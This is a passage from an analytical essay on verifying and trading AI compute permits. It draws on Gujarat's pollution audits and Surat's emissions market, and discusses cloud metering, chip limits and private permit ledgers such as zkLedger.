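Six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was also lower than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This finding is less certain than the change in the reports. Most of the drop was in water pollution, the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers limit the influence of a few extreme readings. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.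 Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, which were likely to be serious only for very high readings. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

About three in ten plants under each system filed no audit report, some because they had closed or claimed to be exempt. Better auditors did not close that gap in coverage. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might start to collude with the auditors over time. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

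### A market with meters in Surat

Three of the four researchers went on to help Gujarat replace occasional visits with continuous monitoring and a cap. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, the world's first market for particulate emissions. The regulator ordered 318 large coal-burning plants around Surat, mostly textile factories, to install monitors in their chimneys. The researchers then randomly placed 162 of the plants in the market, while the other 156 stayed under the old limits on concentration.

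Each permit allowed one kilogram of emissions and expired after a trading period of four to six weeks. The regulator gave plants 80% of the permits for free, according to the size of their boilers, and auctioned the rest. Plants could trade permits every week at prices between 5 and 100 rupees per kilogram. Before the market opened, each plant had to pay a deposit, usually 200,000 rupees. If a plant ended the period without enough permits, the regulator took 200 rupees, at least twelve times the market price, from the deposit for every missing kilogram.

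Two plants tested the regulator's enforcement in the first period. One emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456, and had not paid its deposit. The regulator shut it down until it paid the deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees, or 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 kilograms not covered by permits. The plant reopened after two weeks, and violations were rare after that. Over ten periods between September 2019 and April 2021, plants held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market, 66% of the same plants had met the limit on concentration. This comparison is rough because the two rules differ.

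Emissions were 20 to 30% lower than at the plants outside the market, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. Part of the reduction came from a tighter cap. The regulator first set the cap at 280 tons a month, assuming that every plant ran at full capacity and emitted the highest legal concentration. It lowered the cap to 170 tons after the monitors showed that the first one was much too generous. A compute cap that assumes chips run at 100% utilisation could be too loose in the same way.

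Trading also reduced the running costs of pollution control by an estimated 11% for the same total emissions. Greenstone and colleagues illustrate this with two real plants under false names. If each were limited to 1,090 kilograms of emissions, removing one more kilogram would cost Surat Polyfilm about 6 rupees and Mahadev Textiles about 14. At a permit price of 11.25 rupees, Surat Polyfilm cuts its emissions to 366 kilograms and sells its spare permits, while Mahadev Textiles buys them and emits 1,814. Their total emissions stay the same and both plants save money. Monitoring cost about $5,000 per plant each year, and the researchers estimate that the health benefits would be at least 25 times the costs if the market covered all of Surat's plants that burn solid fuel.

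In an earlier trial, plants that installed the monitors polluted as much as plants without them, because the law did not accept the readings as grounds for a penalty. Meters on AI chips may likewise fail to enforce a limit if governments have not first agreed what happens when a reading is too high.

Surat's rule for missing data was also deliberately harsh. It substituted values that rose with the share of readings a plant had failed to send. The rule worked, and plants in the market reported more regularly than those outside it. But when the market reopened after the Covid lockdown, many factories were still closed, and the rule assigned them high values because their monitors were sending no data. As a result, 37 plants would have been counted as breaking the rules although they had burned little or no coal, so the regulator gave them extra permits. A harsh default therefore needs some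 way for an owner to prove that a machine was off. For idle chips, inspectors' seals on the power supply might provide this proof.

The researchers measured pollution with the same monitors that were used to bill the plants, which is one weakness in the evidence. Plants in the market had much more reason than plants outside it to make their monitors read low, and such tampering would look like a reduction in pollution. The result therefore depends on how well the regulator checked the equipment.

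Gujarat judged the market a success. It brought in the other plants in 2022 and opened a second market in Ahmedabad a year later. But in *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, Ganesan, an outside expert, thinks it may be years before cap-and-trade makes an appreciable difference in India.

### What works without publishing the figures

Several of these features would work just as well if developers kept their figures secret. Substitute values are the easiest to copy. Suppose developer C's chips run at 40% utilisation, and the agreement counts every unmetered hour as if they had run at 100%. If the meters miss 5% of the hours, C's counted compute is 7.5% higher than its real compute, so under a quota of 20 units it can use only 18.6. If they miss 1%, the overcount falls to 1.5%. C gains nothing by switching off a meter, because even chips running at full capacity can't exceed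 the substitute value. C could add these values before sealing its figure and prove that it had applied the rule, without revealing which hours were missing.

Gujarat's audit reforms also don't require publication. Developers could pay into a common fund, have auditors assigned by lot, and have a second team repeat a random part of the work. This would go further than METR's unpaid review of Anthropic, where the company still controlled what METR could publish. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to draw from, while very few organisations understand AI training well enough to audit it. The same auditors would therefore meet the same developers repeatedly, and some might hope to work for them later. Each recheck would also show the developer's secrets to more people. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's books, which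 would also suit AI companies.

Open registries are the part of emissions trading that AI developers can't copy. When every plant's emissions are public, environmental groups, journalists and competitors can look for implausible figures, such as lower reported pollution from a plant that sold more electricity. If developers' figures stay sealed, audits and rechecks have to catch such errors without outside help, so they probably need to sample more of the work than Gujarat's 20%. The parties could still publish how many hours each developer's meters missed, how often rechecks disagreed with the first audit, and who broke the rules.

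Even a public fine could reveal a private figure. If C has a public quota of 20 units and pays a $60 million fine at $10 million per excess unit, everyone can work out that it used 26 units. An official trusted by all parties could instead take the money from a deposit without announcing the amount.

Two American companies could agree on such an official. For the United States and China, the deposit would have to be held somewhere neither could seize it, and each would have to expect the other to accept the loss rather than leave the agreement. Automatic penalties work on power plants in large part because the plants cannot choose to leave the trading program.

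The Acid Rain Program also makes a plant give up future allowances for its excess tons, so that a violation in one year reduces emissions in the next. This works less well for AI, because a developer that goes 6 units over its quota can use 6 fewer the following year but still keep the model it trained and whatever it learned from the research. To deter the developer, the penalty would have to exceed those gains, which could be billions of dollars for a leading model.

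## Tradable permits for AI compute

Two proposals from 2026 would apply cap-and-trade to AI. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February, proposes limiting the training of powerful models for safety. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would instead limit the compute used to run finished models, to save energy and help smaller companies.

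### Permits weighted by risk

Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability. It would then cap the total compute for those runs. Developers would need permits, counted in units of compute, and could trade them.

The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on risk. Independent evaluators would assign each developer a multiplier, which would be lower for stronger safeguards. Suppose A and B each use 40 units of compute for training, and A's multiplier is 0.8 while B's is 1.5. A then needs 32 permits and B needs 60. At $10 million a permit, B would pay $280 million more than A, which gives it a strong reason to improve its safeguards.

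With the multiplier, the cap no longer fixes the amount of compute. A hundred permits cover 100 units at a multiplier of 1, but 125 units if every developer earns 0.8. A safety regulator may accept that, but a rival state that had agreed to a limit of 100 units might not. Developers would also want lenient evaluators, as Gujarat's factories wanted lenient auditors, because so much money would depend on the evaluations.

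Christoph says little about verification. The article describes compute as "metered, logged and billed", notes that cloud companies already track it to the GPU-hour, and compares it to emissions that a regulator can measure at the smokestack. Christoph argues that random audits and rising penalties would make compliance cheaper than evasion, but doesn't describe the meters or say who would read them. Christoph admits that developers may split runs to stay below the threshold and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance.

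Choosing the threshold is also getting harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that early rules were based on pretraining compute, but reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses to answer have since become relatively more important.

### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi think that the race to build bigger models wastes energy and shuts out universities and small companies. They exempt training because they fear that a cap on all compute would damage research. Companies above a certain size would receive free allowances each year for inference:

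allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

In a carbon market, the output might be tonnes of steel, and the benchmark might be the carbon dioxide an efficient steelworks emits per tonne. For AI, the output is the number of FLOPs a company uses for inference, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1. The regulator could raise it to keep a company from moving abroad or to reward clean energy, and lower it to punish past violations or monopolistic behaviour.

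Suppose the benchmark is one unit of energy per unit of compute, and companies X and Y each use 100 units of compute. Each gets 100 allowances. X needs only 0.8 units of energy per unit of compute, so it has 20 allowances to sell or save for later years. Y needs 1.25, so it must buy 25 allowances or cut its compute to 80 units.

Despite its name, this scheme doesn't cap the total. If X and Y both double their output, their allowances double too. Bornstein and Bedi chose the formula partly so that popular services wouldn't have to turn customers away. They expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies improve, and say this will reduce the total. But if the benchmark and the companies' energy needs fall at the same rate, the allowances cover as many FLOPs as before. Bornstein and Bedi also describe grandfathering, which gives each company allowances for a fraction of its past use. This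 would cap the total, but they prefer benchmarks because these reward efficiency better.

### When companies would use less

Bornstein and Bedi prove that, in their model, companies use less compute under the scheme. A company chooses the amount of compute x that maximises its net benefit:

−x^(−k) − a × x

The first term is the model's remaining error, which shrinks as compute grows. The number k sets how fast it shrinks, and a is the cost of a unit of compute. The best choice is:

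x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If the company can sell unused allowances at a price b per unit, every unit it uses is one it can't sell. A unit of compute then costs it a + b, and the best choice falls to:

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 units to about 7.1. If its allowances cover more than about 8.3 units, selling the spare ones leaves it better off than it would be without the scheme.

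The proof assumes that the price is positive and that a company can trade as much as it likes at that price, but a company can sell only if another wants to buy. Three such companies would use 30 units in total without the scheme. If their allowances cover 24 units, the price settles at about 0.0056 and each company uses 8. If the allowances cover 30 or more, no company needs to buy, the price falls to zero and no company uses less. The glut of American sulphur allowances had much the same effect.

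The proof also treats a company's allowances as fixed, but the formula ties them to output. A company exactly at the benchmark earns one more allowance for each extra unit of compute it uses, so it pays nothing extra for that unit and goes back to using 10. A company that beats the benchmark earns more allowances than it uses, so it has a reason to run more compute than it would without the scheme. Basing allowances on a two-year average of output, as the EU does, delays this effect but doesn't remove it.

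Bornstein and Bedi want harsh penalties for exceeding allowances, but they propose no method of metering or audit. Their formula would also reward companies for overreporting compute, because higher reported output brings more free allowances, whereas most limits reward underreporting. An electricity meter can verify the reported energy use but not the reported FLOPs. A company could also relabel customer service as research, the opposite of what auditors would look for under Dean and Larsen's cap.

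*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers a lab that already serves fewer customers than it could in order to keep compute for research. It concludes that a regulator worried about catastrophe would free compute for extra safety work by cutting the lab's research rather than further rationing customers' inference, although different assumptions can reverse some of its comparisons.

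### Cloud companies as record keepers

Christoph's comparison with smokestacks works best for rented chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks keep records and check identities to prevent money laundering. They used President Biden's executive order on AI as their case study. Under that order, the government was beginning to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most of the paper's technical analysis still applies.

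A cloud company's billing data shows which chips a customer rented and for how long, which is enough to estimate roughly how much compute the customer used. Heim and colleagues consider the billing data very hard or impossible for the customer to alter. Data from counters inside the chips, network traffic and power readings can make the estimate more precise, and some cloud companies already collect it to maintain their services.

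A cloud bill is good evidence of how much compute a customer used, because the cloud company wants to charge for every hour and the customer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't use. The cloud company also knows the figure already, so asking it to confirm the figure doesn't reveal it to anyone new. The company could sign and seal each customer's monthly total, and the customer would then have to use that sealed number when the parties add up their compute.

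But a bill doesn't show what the chips were doing. Researchers have trained classifiers that tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, mostly on jobs they ran themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. At that rate, a cloud company that hosts 400 large jobs a month would misjudge about 20.

A developer can also split its work among several cloud companies or accounts, which evades a per-run threshold unless somebody combines the records. A cap on total compute is harder to evade this way because every piece of the job still uses up permits, but the regulator has to know which accounts belong to the same owner. The cloud companies are also not neutral sources for these records, since Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have partnerships with Anthropic.

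### Owners who meter themselves

When Google trains a model on its own chips, no customer receives a bill. Heim and colleagues insist that the rules cover companies that use their own chips, so that none can avoid the rules by calling its use internal. Even with these companies legally covered, there is still no second party with an interest in an accurate figure for the compute used.

Power plants own their emissions monitors, so self-metering doesn't by itself rule out a permit scheme for compute. But testers can check a power plant's monitors against a reference instrument, and nobody has yet built an accepted equivalent for data centres.

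Chips could also enforce the permits themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that count their own operations and stop at a set limit. Software licences could reach existing chips within a year, but the paper gives them a low rating if they depend on the chip's firmware. More secure hardware would take several years. *Keep the Future Human* also describes chips that run only as much training or inference as a "governor" has licensed. A permit would be a code that unlocks a chip for a certain amount of work. This would prevent violations instead of punishing them later, but whoever issued the codes could also shut down a rival's chips. China would not accept the United States having that power, although American companies might accept it from their own government.

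AI chips also differ in performance, while a ton of sulphur dioxide is the same from every chimney. Under a permit system, mistakes in the table that converts chips to H100 equivalents would distort which chips developers buy. If the table counts a chip as two H100s when it does the work of two and a half, each permit covers 25% more compute on that chip, and developers will rush to buy it.

Financial markets are already trying to standardise compute. EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that the American exchange CME has proposed contracts of 730 GPU-hours, equal to one chip running for a month. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) describes a request to allow contracts on both chip rental rates and token prices. These contracts would help to price compute, but they don't show that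 anyone can measure how much is used. CME's would settle in cash, so traders would need a reliable rental price, not a record of what any company's chips had done.

### A fixed cap gets looser

A unit of compute can achieve more each year as algorithms improve, whereas a ton of sulphur dioxide does the same damage whatever technology produced it. Suppose the compute needed for a given model falls by two-thirds a year. A cap of 100 units would then allow as much next year as 300 units do today, and as much as 2,700 after three years. To hold capabilities level, the regulator would have to lower the cap to 33 units after one year, 11 after two and fewer than 4 after three. Cutting it by 10% a year would make little difference, since the effective limit would still grow 2.7-fold annually.

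One remedy is to adjust the limit as models' capabilities change. AI Futures Project suggests that the government measure capabilities regularly and change its compute rules in response. It acknowledges that even a rule reserving all compute for outside customers would not stop people from finding more efficient ways to run models. A permit regulator could also measure capabilities regularly and issue fewer permits whenever they rose faster than planned. Developers would dislike this, because they order chips and build data centres years ahead.

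Bornstein and Bedi allow inference permits to be saved for later, but allowing this under a cap on training would be a serious mistake. At the same rate of improvement, 10 units saved for three years would achieve as much as 270 units used when they were issued. Training permits should therefore expire quickly, as Surat's did after each trading period of a few weeks.

Scarce compute may speed up improvements in algorithms. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. They want permits to have a milder version of this effect. The effect is a drawback for Christoph's purpose, because better algorithms also help anyone training a model in secret.

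### Moving abroad

AI developers can leave a country's permit scheme more easily than the power plants that supply its grid, because they can rent chips on another continent and serve their customers from there. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and would prevent it by giving allowances away. Free allowances may keep a company from leaving to save money, but they do little to stop one from leaving to train a model larger than its permits allow.

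Heim and colleagues think oversight through cloud companies can succeed only if many countries adopt it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making countries join by stopping exports of advanced chips to any state without a certified system of regulation. This could work on countries that depend on imported chips, but it would put less pressure on China as China makes more of its own. A government could also require permits for every model sold on its market, wherever the developer trained it, but this would not affect a state that trained models for its own army.

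### Selling ten units in private

If these problems could be solved, developers could trade permits without revealing how many they hold. Narula, Vasquez and Virza, in *zkLedger*, designed a shared record book for banks in 2018 that would suit this well. It is a table with a column for each participant and a row for each trade, and every entry is sealed with the additive commitments described earlier. Suppose five developers hold 100 permits, and A sells 10 to B:

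| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits before | 40 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 100 |
| Trade | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permits after | 30 | 35 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 100 |
| Compute used | 28 | 33 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 93 |
| Permits left over | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The public sees only that the permits total 100 before and after the trade. Everything else in the table stays sealed, including the total used. The trade goes like this:

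1. A and B agree on the amount and the price privately.
2. A writes a row with five seals, on −10, +10 and three zeros. Nobody else can tell which seals hide a zero.
3. A chooses the random numbers in the seals so that they add up to zero. If the five amounts also add up to zero, the product of the five seals is exactly 1. Anyone can check this, and it shows that A has not created any permits.
4. A gives a range proof that its column, including the new row, still adds up to zero or more. This shows that it had 10 permits to sell.
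5. A proves that it knows its own secret key. Without this rule, A could write −10 in D's column and sell D's permits.
6. Everyone multiplies the new seals into the old ones, which gives valid seals on the new balances.

At the end of the period, each developer proves that its compute is within its sealed balance, as it would with a quota. B passes with 2 permits left. Without the trade, it would have been 8 permits short and unable to produce a proof.

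The balances of all five must be for the same moment. Otherwise A could lend permits to B for B's check and take them back before its own. In zkLedger, the auditor specifies a time when asking for a balance, so transfers made after the question arrives can't change the answer.

The computing required is small enough to be practical. Narula and colleagues' system answered auditors' questions about 100,000 transactions in less than 10 milliseconds. Each row gets longer with more participants, but this hardly matters with five. The seals' weakness against quantum computers would matter more here, because a forger with such a computer could create permits out of nothing. *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (2026) describes a newer design meant to withstand quantum attacks.

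In zkLedger, banks can't hide assets from an auditor because the assets exist only in the table. Permits also exist only in the table, so it can prove that nobody has sold the same permit twice. But compute exists outside the table, so the table can't show whether B used more than the 33 units it sealed.

### What five traders can still learn

Traders also need a way to find a price without showing each other their offers. Danish sugar beet farmers did this in January 2008 using secure multiparty computation. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes this as the technique's first large-scale practical use. The farmers were trading contracts that gave them the right to deliver beets to Danisco, Denmark's only sugar producer. They didn't want Danisco to see their bids, because it could use them when it renegotiated the contracts. In a survey,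 78% agreed that keeping the bids confidential was important.

About 1,200 bidders sent encrypted lists of how much they would buy or sell at each possible price. Three computers, run by Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers, jointly searched for the price at which supply came closest to demand. They compared supply and demand at the middle price, ruled out the half of the prices that could not contain the answer, and repeated this with the remaining half. With 1,024 possible prices, ten comparisons are enough. In an example from ERCIM News' *Trading sugar beet quotas*, the best price is 199 kroner, at which farmers want to buy 2,349 tons and sell about 2,057.

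The Danish system published the price and how much each bidder would buy or sell at that price. This reveals little about a farmer's bids at other prices, but among five AI developers it would show that developer B was short of compute. To prevent this, the computers would have to send each developer only its own result.

Even then, A and B know about their own trade. If A sells B 10 permits every quarter, A can follow B's growth fairly well. The other three know less, because zkLedger shows only when a trade happened and what kind of asset changed hands. C can tell that the seller and buyer are among the other four, which leaves 12 possibilities. It can narrow these down if it notices A and B exchanging messages. Narula and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against someone watching the network, and that frequent audits can reveal individual trades. If an auditor learned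 every balance after each trade, a drop from 40 to 30 would show that 10 permits had been sold.

Developers could hide when they trade by each adding a row every week, filled with zeros if they had not traded. The price is harder to hide. If it jumps by half soon after B opens a new data centre, the others will guess that B is about to start a large training run. This is less of a problem in a market with 1,200 bidders, where one buyer barely moves the price.

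Allocating permits can reveal more about a company than trading them. Under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, a company that receives 90 allowances with a benchmark of 0.9 and an assistance factor of 1 must have an output of 100. If the regulator publishes the allowances, the benchmark and the assistance factor, anyone can calculate the company's output.

Sealed balances also make it harder to notice that someone is hoarding permits. A could buy up the spare ones to keep C from training its next model. zkLedger lets a regulator ask for a measure of concentration, such as the sum of the squared market shares. In the example, this sum falls from 2,658 to 2,558 when A sells to B. Publishing the exact number after each trade would give the others another clue about the sealed balances, so the regulator should reveal only whether it is above an agreed level. The regulator could also hold back some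 permits and auction them every quarter, so that C would have another seller if A refused.
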